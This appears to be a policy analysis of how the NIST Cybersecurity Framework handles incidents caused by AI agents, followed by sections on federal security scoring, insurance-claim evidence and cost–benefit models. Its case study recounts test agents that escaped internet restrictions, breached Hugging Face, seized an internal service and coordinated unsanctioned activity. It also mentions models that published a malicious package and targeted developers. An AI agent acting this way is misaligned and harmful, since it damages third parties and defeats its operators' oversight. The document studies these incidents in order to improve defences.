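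As another compromise, software could suspend an account for 15 minutes while someone reviews the evidence. This does little harm if the alarm is false, and it delays an AI agent as long as it would a person, but it helps only if someone is available to do the review. Haigh advises organizations to be able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running.

An attacker who learned that the hospital isolates machines automatically might try to set off the alarms on purpose, and could then close a ward without breaking into anything. Staff can also be tricked into isolating machines, but they would do it more slowly than an automated system, which can respond several times a second.

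Some of the delay is organizational. CISA advises organizations to decide in advance who has the authority to contain an attack, and to practice containing one. If the hospital's night technician can disconnect the records server without waking an executive, the response may take minutes instead of an hour. A person still considers whether the wards can manage without the server.

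## Whether one organization's response can end an incident caused by an AI agent

A technician who disconnects the hospital's records server in time protects the records, but the agent that was trying to reach them may still be running on someone else's computers. In the CSF, a single organization achieves each outcome, on systems it owns or can influence through a contract. When one organization runs the agent and another suffers the damage, each may be able to end only its own part of the incident.

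The best-documented case is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents run by OpenAI carried it out, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Both companies later published detailed accounts.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents got past the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI worked with two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved.

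Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers (server programs) that process Hugging Face's datasets, and copied four of the company's private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several server clusters in less than 13 hours.

The known damage was small for such wide access. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently related to the test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). A criminal gang with the same access could have done far more harm.

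### Two timelines

The table sets the two companies' steps side by side, with the CSF function that each step fits best.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | | A team notices agents using the internet without permission (Detect) |
| 27 June | | An alert shows agents scanning the internal network (Detect). Staff investigate and let the test continue (Respond) |
| 5–7 July | | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, take it offline and cancel their credentials (Respond). They rebuild it and resume testing (Recover) |
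| 11–13 July | Monitoring connects several signs of an intrusion (Detect). Staff cut off the agents' access (Respond) | |
| By 16 July | Staff close the flaws and replace stolen credentials (Respond), and rebuild the affected machines (Recover). The company tells the police and the public (Respond) | |
| 17 July | | The company asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data (Detect) |
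| 19 July | | An alert shows unusual activity in its own systems (Detect). Staff start stopping the tests (Respond) |
| 20 July | Staff recognize credentials that OpenAI asks about (Respond) | Staff realize that the attacker was their own agents, tell Hugging Face and block the test (Respond) |
| 21 July | | The company announces its role (Respond) |
| 25–29 July | | The company stops all use of the experimental model, then finds and shuts down one more version of it (Respond) |

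Every step fits a CSF function, so the framework describes each company's side of the incident well, but it has no way to show that both sides belong to one incident. Hugging Face's side lasted about 58 hours, from the agents' first success against its production servers to the last of their actions that it could recover. OpenAI's side lasted 64 days, from the first warning to the last shutdown, though some of the early activity came from unrelated training runs.

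### Who detected the attack

Hugging Face detected an attack without knowing whose it was, and OpenAI detected misbehaving agents without knowing that they had attacked Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts through security alerts with finding the intrusion. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that Hugging Face's defenses blocked many of the agents' attempts over several days without anyone reacting, and that when the monitoring did recognize an attack, it failed to get the staff's attention. The agents also used a single key to register 181 devices without setting off an alert. Kaspersky sells security products, so it has an interest in pointing out such failures, but they are ordinary ones under Protect and Detect, and Hugging Face could correct them without anyone's help. It has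 since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI had more time to respond and missed more chances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One example is the June decision to let a test continue. In July, OpenAI paused its cyber tests after agents took over an internal service, but restarted them on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were coordinating.

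Since the incident, OpenAI has extended its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate afterward, when it knew what to look for, so a real warning might have come later. Only an agent's operator could get such a warning, because a victim can't read an attacking agent's reasoning.

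OpenAI finally discovered the connection to Hugging Face while investigating an alert about agents attacking its own systems on 19 July. If the agents had not attacked those systems, the company might have taken much longer to learn what they had done elsewhere.

### Who could stop it

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. Dubach, a blogger who worked through the company's timeline, dates the end of the agents' access to 13 July. Hugging Face's response succeeded in containing the incident, as RS.MI-01 calls for, with no cooperation from the agents' operator.

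OpenAI did not begin to stop the tests until six days later. In the meantime, nothing Hugging Face had done to its own servers would have protected another company from the agents.

OpenAI could stop the agents, but it couldn't have ended the incident alone either. Shutting down an agent doesn't cancel the passwords it has stolen or remove the programs it has left on a victim's servers, and other agents can still use both. OpenAI saw this on its own network on 19 July, when agents built on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of an internal service.

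Other organizations also had a part in the response, because each controlled something that Hugging Face did not. The software company JFrog had to fix flaws in a product that OpenAI used in its test environment, since other customers might be running it too. The agents had taken over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left exposed, and used it as a base for the attack. They stored stolen data in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls only Organization 1.

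### What each company knew

On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask about the attack. Neither company knew then that OpenAI's own agents had carried it out.

The two companies made the connection three days later, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have it cancel Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI had found among its agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled two of them because of the breach. Its own investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realized it was responsible.

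The facts that solved the case were two credentials, a server name and an account name, which would have fit in a short email. Neither company had a reason to send the other such a list. If they had compared lists on 14 July, they might have made the match nearly a week sooner, provided each had found its half of the details by then.

After the match, OpenAI and Hugging Face still needed information from each other. An operator can see what its agents tried to do and why, but as the TechRadar columnist points out, only the organization they acted on can see what those actions did. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* divides the two companies' first disclosures in the same way, with OpenAI supplying the motive, which Hugging Face could not. Knowing the motive helped Hugging Face because, if the agents had come for test answers, its customers'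 other data was less likely to be the target.

### What Hugging Face could and could not do alone

Hugging Face did much of the investigation itself, though it still depended on AI models that others had built. It first tried to analyze its records of the attack with models that other companies host, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would normally take days. A small clinic without such hardware could not have done the same.

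Hugging Face also obtained some of the agents' logs from the application on Modal during what it calls a "counter-intervention". The logs were on a machine it didn't own, and it is unclear from the summary that Schneier quotes whether the owner had agreed. RS.AN-07 covers collecting incident data but gives no guidance on whether an organization may access someone else's machine to do so.

Hugging Face needed OpenAI for at least three things: shutting the agents down, confirming that every version of the model had stopped running, and deleting the data that the agents had already copied to OpenAI's systems, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's private account. Even OpenAI was wrong about whether every version had stopped until 29 July.

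### An asset to one company and an attacker to the other

The two companies could apply the same CSF outcomes to the same agents and end up with different work.

| Outcome | OpenAI, which ran the agents | Hugging Face, which they attacked |
|---|---|---|
| ID.AM-02: inventory of software, services and systems | Lists the model, its versions and the tests that use it | Lists its own workers, but can't list the agents |
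| ID.RA-03: internal and external threats | Records the agents as an internal threat | Records agents of unknown origin as an external threat |
| PR.AA-05: limited permissions | Decides what the agents may use | Decides what an intruder can reach from one worker |
| DE.CM-09: monitoring of hardware and software | Watches the agents' reasoning and actions | Watches for the effects on its servers |
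| RS.MI-01: containment | Stops the tests | Cuts off access |
| RS.MI-02: eradication | Withdraws the model and secures its weights | Removes what the agents installed and rebuilds machines |

In most rows, the operator's response is easier, or at least more effective. OpenAI could have stopped all the agents by ending the tests, while Hugging Face had to block every route that any of them might find. OpenAI had the harder job only in the inventory row, because it had to know about every version of an experimental model. It found one version more than a week after it began shutting the model down.

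This is good evidence that the CSF works for an agent's operator, since the framework already included the outcomes that would have prevented the attack. But they would have prevented it only if OpenAI had considered Hugging Face's losses as well as its own when applying them. When the staff on call decided in June that a test could continue, they were judging activity inside OpenAI's network. Under GV.OC-02, an organization considers the expectations of outside stakeholders, but it might not easily think to include a company that hosts datasets among those a laboratory test could harm.

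### Medicare, Anthropic's tests and the UK institute

Three other incidents involved different combinations of organizations.

The TechRadar columnist lists the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance, among the outside systems that AI companies' agents reached. This is apparently the breach that he says OpenAI took 84 days to report to Australia, though he doesn't describe what the agent did. Here the operator seems to have informed the victim, whereas in the Hugging Face case the victim announced the attack and the operator recognized it later. If the agency hadn't noticed the intrusion itself, it couldn't respond until OpenAI chose to report it, and it would have less power over a foreign company than over an Australian one.

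The breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July also involved an evaluation partner, whose misunderstanding with Anthropic had left the test machines online. The CSF handles this kind of failure well, because the two organizations had a working relationship and could have agreed in advance who would check the connection. Such an agreement falls under GV.SC-02, which covers the security roles of suppliers, customers and partners.

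The framework is less helpful for what happened next, when one of the models published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download code. A security vendor's system and 14 others installed it. Anthropic could stop the model and PyPI could withdraw the package, but each organization that had installed it still had to remove its own copy. None of these organizations had hired Anthropic or the partner, so no contract specified who would warn them.

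In its test runs that month, the UK AI Security Institute operated models it had not built. Most of the unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which targeted real developers. The institute could end a run and preserve the evidence. But if the behavior came from the model's training, only Anthropic could change it, and other operators of the model would face the same risk until it did.

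It is hard to say how common such cases are. The TechRadar columnist counted roughly 30 disclosed incidents, about half of which reached an outside party. If the same share holds for his larger tally of over 80, at least 40 did. Both counts rely mostly on what AI companies chose to report, and they omit any incident that neither the operator nor the victim noticed.

### Outcomes that reach across the boundary

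The CSF does mention other organizations. Five Subcategories bear on the exchange between OpenAI and Hugging Face.

| Outcome | How it applied | Where it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| RS.CO-02: stakeholders are notified of incidents | Hugging Face told the police and the public, and OpenAI told Hugging Face | A victim can't notify an operator it hasn't identified |
| RS.CO-03: information is shared with designated stakeholders | The companies compared credentials | Neither had reason to designate the other until 20 July |
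| GV.SC-08: relevant suppliers and third parties take part in incident planning, response and recovery | OpenAI used Hugging Face's services, so it could have included it in its plans | A victim with no such link is in nobody's plans |
| DE.CM-06: the organization monitors its outside service providers | OpenAI heard of its provider's breach and asked about its own data | It points the customer's attention at the provider, not at the customer's own agents |
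| ID.RA-08: the organization has a process for handling reports of vulnerabilities | JFrog could receive OpenAI's report of a flaw | It covers weaknesses, not a report that an organization's agent is attacking someone |

The supply-chain outcomes are written for danger that passes from a supplier to its customer, but here the customer's agents attacked the supplier. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a careful customer following DE.CM-06 would, but the inquiry did not reveal the attacker because OpenAI was looking for harm to itself.

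A useful repair could be modeled on ID.RA-08, which covers vulnerability disclosures. Software companies commonly publish an address where outsiders can report flaws, and an AI company could do the same for people who suspect that one of its agents has broken into their systems. Hugging Face could then have sent the traces it found to each of the few companies that train the most capable models and asked them to check their logs. NIST could add this as an Implementation Example without changing the Core. These log checks would miss an attacker running an open-weight model privately, which Hugging Face considered possible at the time.

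### If the operator is unknown, unwilling or absent

Hugging Face was fortunate that OpenAI, which operated the agent that attacked it, found the connection itself, admitted it within a day or so and shared what it knew. No CSF outcome specifies who has to act when an operator does none of this.

For a week after the intrusion ended, the agent's operator was unknown. Hugging Face could contain the damage and report it to the police, as the CSF suggests, but no one was assigned to identify the operator. A hospital in the same position would have to decide when to reconnect its systems without knowing whether the agent was still running.

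An unwilling operator might deny that the agent was its own or refuse to release transcripts that could be used against it in court. Under GV.SC-05, the hospital can write a duty to cooperate into its contract with its own AI supplier, but that duty would not bind an AI company the hospital has never dealt with. That company could meet RS.CO-03 by sharing information only with stakeholders it had designated, and it could leave the hospital off the list.

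An operator can also be *absent*, for instance if an agent is running from copied weights on machines whose owners don't know about it. Those owners then have to stop the agent one at a time, or a government with the authority to act against the machines has to do it. PR.PS-05 calls for each owner to prevent unauthorized software from running, but the Framework has no outcome for finding the other owners or making sure they act.

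A defender of NIST could fairly object that this asks too much of a guide for a single organization. A hospital's fire plan gives the fire brigade's number without explaining who runs the brigade. Most of the problem is that, while an organization can report a break-in to the police, no emergency service is responsible for finding a stray agent's operator and having the agent switched off. The CSF can't create such a service, though it could prompt organizations to agree beforehand on whom they would call.

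### What existing law requires

NIST can also reply that laws should assign duties between organizations. RS.CO calls for coordination as required by laws, regulations or policies. A legal duty to warn an agent's victims would enter each AI company's security program through GV.OC-03, and a duty to verify customers would enter each cloud provider's program the same way.

That works only if such laws exist. Four prominent ones show how the duties are divided at present.

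| Law | Who has to report | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | A hospital that suffers a breach of patient data | Patients and the federal health department | 60 days from discovery, for patients |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | The organization responsible for the personal data | The data protection authority, and in serious cases the people affected | 72 hours where feasible, for the authority |
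| SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI | The developer of a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| The EU's AI Act | The provider of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |

The two privacy laws require the organization that held the data to report a breach, so a hospital would have to report a break-in by an AI company's agent as its own breach. The two AI laws require the AI company to report to a government. None of the four laws plainly requires the company to tell the hospital. The US agencies' practices include this notice, but they are voluntary.

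SB 53 might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. In the remaining kind, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents' behavior met that description.

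Criminal law is also hard to apply. Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that got out of control and disabled many computers in 1988. A court convicted Morris, and an appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to access the computers without authorization, not that he meant to damage them. By OpenAI's account, no one at the company intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. That makes its position different from Morris's, though it may not protect the company from a civil suit for negligence. A prosecution or lawsuit settles who was to blame afterward, but it does not stop an agent that is still running.

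Community Profiles could fill some of the gap sooner than legislation could. A Profile shared by AI companies and the organizations that host data and computing power could set a common contact point for reports about agents, a deadline for warning victims, and a minimum period for keeping logs. It could link these to existing outcomes such as GV.SC-02, RS.CO-02 and PR.PS-04. If such a Profile had been in place, OpenAI and Hugging Face might have compared their evidence within days of the breach.

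A Profile is voluntary, however, so it would help most with operators who were already willing to cooperate. Legislators could get many of the others to comply by making the warning compulsory. If an agent no longer has an operator, legislators would have to place the duty on whoever owns the machines it runs on.

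## Whether a better score on the functions means smaller losses

A taxonomy can sort defenses well without showing whether any of them works. An AI company could adopt every Profile and obey every law on warning victims while its agents broke into hospitals as often as before. Finding out whether defenses work requires comparing what organizations do with what they lose, and most CSF-based scoring covers only what they do.

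### How inspectors general score federal agencies

US federal agencies are a good source of scores. A 2017 executive order requires them to use the CSF, and a 2014 law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), requires a yearly independent evaluation of each agency's security by its inspector general or an outside auditor. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the inspectors general's council (CIGIE) set the evaluation questions, called metrics, and group them by CSF function.

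CIGIE's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Metrics Evaluator's Guide* (2025) lists 20 core metrics, which inspectors assess every year, and 5 new ones. Each metric has five maturity levels. One of the new metrics covers Profiles, the CSF's statements of current and target outcomes.

| Level | What the agency does about Profiles |
|---|---|
| 1: Ad hoc | Has no formal process for them |
| 2: Defined | Has a policy for developing them and has decided what they cover |
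| 3: Consistently implemented | Maintains Current and Target Profiles, and carries out a plan to close the gaps |
| 4: Managed and measurable | Tracks its progress against measurable objectives and aligns its investments with the Profiles |
| 5: Optimized | Monitors its objectives in near real time and adjusts its targets using threat intelligence and predictive analytics |

OMB considers level 4 effective, though an inspector general may call a program effective at a lower level. None of the five levels requires the agency to have fewer or smaller incidents. CIGIE does urge inspectors to consider the practical effect of weak controls as well as whether controls exist. It suggests that they accept evidence such as a fall in incidents, faster responses or the results of simulated attacks, but requires none of these.

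Govern became the sixth scored function in fiscal year 2025, after CSF 2.0 introduced it. Adding metrics can change a score even if security stays the same. The inspector general of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD OIG) gave the department 3.13 on the core metrics and 2.67 on the new ones. An average over all 25 metrics would be 3.04, lower than the core score.

An agency can also comply with FISMA and still score badly. The Federal Housing Finance Agency's inspector general (FHFA OIG, 2026) reports that auditors found that the agency complied with the law but rated its program at level 2 and not effective. HHS OIG reports that the Department of Health and Human Services did not reach level 4 in any of the six functions in 2025, and that auditors rated it not effective for the sixth year in a row.

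The metrics don't collect data on losses, so these ratings can't be used to check whether agencies with low scores lost more. CIGIE (2024) tested whether an agency's maturity in each function predicted its overall rating, but both are inspectors' judgments. *Cybersecurity* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that inspectors rated only 8 of 23 civilian agencies effective in fiscal year 2022. Agencies and inspectors told GAO that some metrics did not always evaluate programs accurately, and that they wanted metrics that accounted for risk, staffing and agency size.

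A GAO auditor made much the same complaint to Congress in 2009, according to Nextgov's *Improved FISMA scores don't add up to better security, auditor says* (2009). He thought the metrics then in use had probably been useful when many agencies lacked basic controls, but no longer showed how well agencies carried out those controls.

### Maturity, controls and losses

Suppose the hospital wants staff to give a second proof of identity when they log in (multi-factor authentication). An auditor could assess the maturity of the hospital's process by asking whether it has a policy on this that it enforces and reviews. The auditor could also measure the presence of the control by counting the accounts that use a second factor. Neither check would show whether the hospital loses less to intruders.

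The difference can be large. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 accounts, an attacker has a 1 percent chance of taking over each in a year, and a second factor cuts that chance by 99 percent.

| Accounts with a second factor | Chance that an attacker takes over at least one account |
|---|---|
| None | Almost 100% |
| 950 | 45% |
| All 1,000 | 9.5% |

The hospital would probably score well with 95 percent of its accounts covered by a control that is 99 percent effective, but it would still face almost even odds of a compromised account. The calculation treats each account as an independent risk. An attacker who searched for the 50 unprotected accounts would have a better chance of compromising one.

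### What the CSF's users could show

In the most direct attempt to find out whether the CSF helps, GAO recommended that the federal agencies responsible for the 16 US critical infrastructure sectors, such as banking, energy and water, collect and report any improvements from using the framework. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that the agencies had identified improvements in two sectors and taken first steps in three. They had not started in the other 11.

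The clearest figures come from 146 water utilities that volunteered for technical assessments. They initially reported carrying out 38 percent of the activities that the assessors had derived from the framework, and 50 percent after two follow-up assessments. If the reports are accurate, the utilities made real progress on those activities, but the figures don't measure whether they suffered fewer attacks as a result.

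Of 57 energy-sector organizations that answered questions about the framework, 12 said it had improved their basic practices, 11 their risk management and 7 their incident response. In an earlier GAO review, all 12 organizations examined reported benefits, but all 12 had chosen to use the framework, so the review would have missed organizations that saw no point in it.

Eight of the nine responsible agencies told GAO that they could not get useful information because the framework is voluntary. Five said that its direct effect was hard to measure. Energy officials gave the example that if an organization installs a security tool in line with the framework and the tool stops an attack, nobody knows whether to credit the tool or the framework. For most sectors, nobody had checked whether the CSF reduces losses, so GAO's findings don't show that it fails to.

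### Evidence from insurance claims

Researchers know more about individual controls. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour (2024) extracted 128 results from 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from academia, that compared security measures with what happened to real organizations. The studies measured different things, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top instead of averaging the effects.

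Reducing the attack surface came first, and fast patching came second. Reducing the attack surface means removing or closing whatever an attacker could reach and the business doesn't need, such as unused network ports, and securing the settings of what remains (hardening). Some of the most specific results come from the insurance broker Marsh and the insurers Coalition and At-Bay, which can see which customers file claims.

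| What the company compared | Result | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Customers that harden their systems with those that don't | 5.58 times less likely to claim | Marsh |
| The same for close control of administrator accounts | 2.92 times | Marsh |
| The same for monitoring of individual machines | 2.23 times | Marsh |
| The same for multi-factor authentication | 1.44 times | Marsh |
| Customers running software its maker no longer supports with others | 3.69 times more likely to claim | Coalition |
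| Customers with one unresolved critical vulnerability with others | 33% more likely to claim | Coalition |
| Customers using their own Microsoft email servers with users of Microsoft's or Google's cloud email | 0.19% filed claims, against 0.14% and 0.07% | At-Bay |

Multi-factor authentication did worst of the 11 controls Marsh tested, even though a Microsoft study found that it reduced compromises of individual accounts by 99 percent. Woods and Seymour suggest that organizations may roll it out inconsistently, which would fit the example of the 50 unprotected accounts. Marsh's customers may also face more capable attackers. Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organization implements a control matters more than whether it has one, and they doubt that laws requiring particular controls would reduce risk much.

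Most of these results are correlations, and careful organizations tend to do many things well. One study found that organizations with multi-factor authentication paid a ransom in 69 percent of cases, against 81 percent for those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help restore encrypted files, so the organizations that used it were probably better run in general. The 5.58 for hardening could partly reflect the same effect.

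Commercial interests may also have biased the findings. Woods and Seymour are affiliated with Coalition, whose claims data they use. The industry studies had no academic peer review, often left out details of their methods and did not report sample sizes consistently. Microsoft was evaluating its own product. But the measures that ranked highest are mostly ones an organization's own staff can carry out with free public guidance, and a review distorted by sales would more likely have favored measures that have to be bought.

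### Which functions have evidence behind them

Sorted by function, the evidence in the review is very uneven.

| Function | Best evidence on losses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Board oversight and a chief security officer went with cheaper breaches, ranking 16th and 18th among 26 factors | A single study, by IBM |
| Identify | An incident response plan, with testing, ranked third among the same factors | The same study |
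| Protect | Hardening, patching and supported software, across several studies | Mostly correlations |
| Detect | Monitoring of machines and of logs ranked third and fourth in Marsh's study | Relies on customers' own answers |
| Respond | Having an incident response team ranked fifth in IBM's study | The same study again |
| Recover | Organizations able to recover paid a ransom in 65% of cases, against 84% for the rest | Close to true by definition |

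Good evidence links Protect to smaller losses, and some evidence links Detect to them. Govern, Identify, Respond and Recover each have little evidence of their own, though Identify deserves part of the credit for patching, since someone has to find a flaw before fixing it. Govern is the largest function, but almost no evidence shows that its outcomes reduce losses. The evidence for backups is also weak, as organizations that had them were no less likely to pay a ransom.

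Respond and Recover may still be useful. Researchers could measure ports and patches by scanning a network from outside, but a scan can't detect a response plan. Using claims as the outcome also favors prevention. If the hospital cuts its loss from an attack from 12 service-hours to 6, it may still file one claim, so a study that counts claims would find no benefit.

Federal agencies seem to be weak in hardening, where the evidence for smaller losses is strongest. According to MeriTalk, inspectors general have consistently given them lower ratings for configuration management, which includes much of hardening, and for risk management and supply chains. An agency that raised its overall score by improving its governance documents might reduce its losses less than one that raised it by fixing its settings.

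A combined score can still be informative if it measures the right things. In two of the studies, the best predictor of claims or ransomware was an overall rating from BitSight, which scans networks and sells the ratings. The rating is based on how an organization has set up and patched its systems, rather than largely on how it manages them, as a maturity level is.

The review's data ends in 2023, before AI agents could carry out most of an intrusion. Hardening and patching should still help, because the agents described in 2026 mostly use known techniques. Patching may need to be faster, however. Marsh's customers filed fewer claims if they patched serious flaws within seven days, but an agent that needs only hours to exploit a flaw could attack on the first day.

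### The Gordon–Loeb model

Even a control that reduces losses may cost more than it saves. NIST advises organizations to weigh costs and benefits before moving to a higher, more rigorous Tier, but version 1.1 did not explain how. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2020), in *Integrating cost–benefit analysis into the NIST Cybersecurity Framework via the Gordon–Loeb Model*, proposed using a model that the first two had published in 2002. It has four quantities:

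- L is the loss from a breach.
- v is the probability of a breach in one period, such as a year, without further spending.
- z is the amount spent on security.
- s(z, v) is the probability of a breach after that spending.

The organization chooses z to maximize its expected net benefit, [v − s(z, v)]L − z. The model assumes that each extra dollar reduces the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad classes of the function s, the best z is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss vL. Later work extended this limit to many other functions. The best z is often well below the limit.

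Suppose a breach would cost the hospital $20 million and has a 30 percent chance of happening this year. The expected loss is $6 million, so the hospital should spend at most about $2.2 million. To find the best amount, it needs a formula for s. Gordon and colleagues use s = v/(1 + z/2) in their example, with money in millions. The hospital then minimizes vL/(1 + z/2) + z, and setting the derivative to zero gives z = √(2vL) − 2. For the hospital this is √12 − 2, or $1.46 million, about 24 percent of the expected loss.

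Gordon and colleagues treat each Tier as an amount of spending. With the costs they assume for illustration, the hospital's choices are as follows.

| Tier | Spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 30% | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| 1 | $0.1 million | 28.6% | $5.7 million | $5.8 million |
| 2 | $1 million | 20% | $4.0 million | $5.0 million |
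| 3 | $3 million | 12% | $2.4 million | $5.4 million |
| 4 | $7 million | 6.7% | $1.3 million | $8.3 million |

Each Tier reduces the expected loss, but Tier 2 is the cheapest overall, and Tier 4 would leave the hospital worse off than if it spent nothing. Tier 4 could still be worthwhile if it brought other benefits, such as customers who deal only with Tier 4 organizations.

The table isn't evidence that higher Tiers reduce losses, because the model assumes they do. Two hospitals could also spend $3 million each and get very different results if one bought system hardening and the other bought policy documents.

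The hospital's calculation also leaves out other people's losses. If a breach cost patients and neighboring hospitals another $20 million, the best amount to spend for everyone combined would be $2.9 million, which is twice the best amount for the hospital alone and more than 37 percent of the hospital's own expected loss.

### An attacker that adapts

The model combines the threat and the hospital's weaknesses in a single number, v, which stays fixed while the hospital decides what to spend. That is reasonable for a risk such as fire, because installing sprinklers in one room doesn't make a fire more likely in another. But an attacker responds to defenses by looking for a weaker point, and an AI agent can do this many times with little effort.

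Suppose an agent can enter the hospital by any of three routes, and closing each route costs $1.5 million. The agent tries them all, so its chance of success stays at 30 percent until the hospital closes the last one, and then falls to zero.

| Routes closed | Spending | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $6 million | $6 million |
| 1 | $1.5 million | $6 million | $7.5 million |
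| 2 | $3 million | $6 million | $9 million |
| 3 | $4.5 million | $0 | $4.5 million |

Closing all three routes is the best choice, although it costs 75 percent of the expected loss. The 37 percent ceiling doesn't apply because only the last $1.5 million reduces losses, whereas the model requires the first dollars to reduce them the most. A hospital that judged each step separately would never start, because closing the first route alone prevents no losses. A score that gave equal credit for each route would rise from zero to two-thirds once two were closed, even though losses hadn't fallen.

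This example is extreme, because real attackers don't always try everything and many give up on a difficult target. Human attackers also adapt. Agents make the problem worse mainly because each attempt takes little effort, so an attacker can make more of them. If each attempt has a 3.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts a year give the attacker a 30 percent chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give it 97 percent. That increase in attempts would more than triple the hospital's v without any change in its defenses.

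The three researchers published a new paper on the model in 2026, with AI-driven attacks in mind. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) acknowledges that the model is static but points out that organizations can keep updating the probability of attack, the potential loss and the effectiveness of their spending. Updating would deal with the rise from 30 to 97 percent if the hospital noticed it. Updating helps less with the three routes, where the problem is the shape of s rather than an outdated number.

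In *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues let the model's defenses lose value over time and found that the efficient level of protection was higher than in the original. A steady rate of decay can represent an attacker that learns gradually, but not one that reads an error message and changes its approach a second later.

### Using AI to assess a Profile

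Organizations are also starting to use AI to describe their own defenses. In August 2026, NIST published a draft of its *Quick-Start Guide for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for CSF Analysis and Reporting*. It gives three examples, in which AI compares an organization's policies with the outcomes under Govern, drafts a Current Profile, and drafts a Target Profile. Readers can try the examples on the records of an imaginary bank.

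To draft a Current Profile, an organization gives a generative AI model its policies, audit findings, scan results and notes from staff interviews. The model fills in a row for each outcome, cites its sources and, where the interviews allow, marks the practice as a strength, partial or a gap. NIST expects this to cut the time needed for a first draft from weeks to hours. It could also reveal contradictions that a person might miss, such as a patching policy that nobody is following, according to the latest scan.

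NIST warns that the examples "are not prescriptive assessment or assurance methodologies". Qualified people should review the model's output, because it can contain plausible but made-up details and can vary from day to day. NIST also suggests comparing the results of several AI tools, which would catch some of these errors but not a false statement in the documents given to all of them.

The instructions for the Current Profile address part of that problem by having the model list the outcomes for which the sources contain little or no evidence, and those where its answer rests on "documented process rather than observed practice". A hospital could use that list to decide what to test. But it could also have AI write better policies and then have AI assess them, which would improve its Profile without changing its systems. If the hospital claims in its policy that it can restore patient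 records within two days, the most useful check is to restore them on a spare machine and time it.
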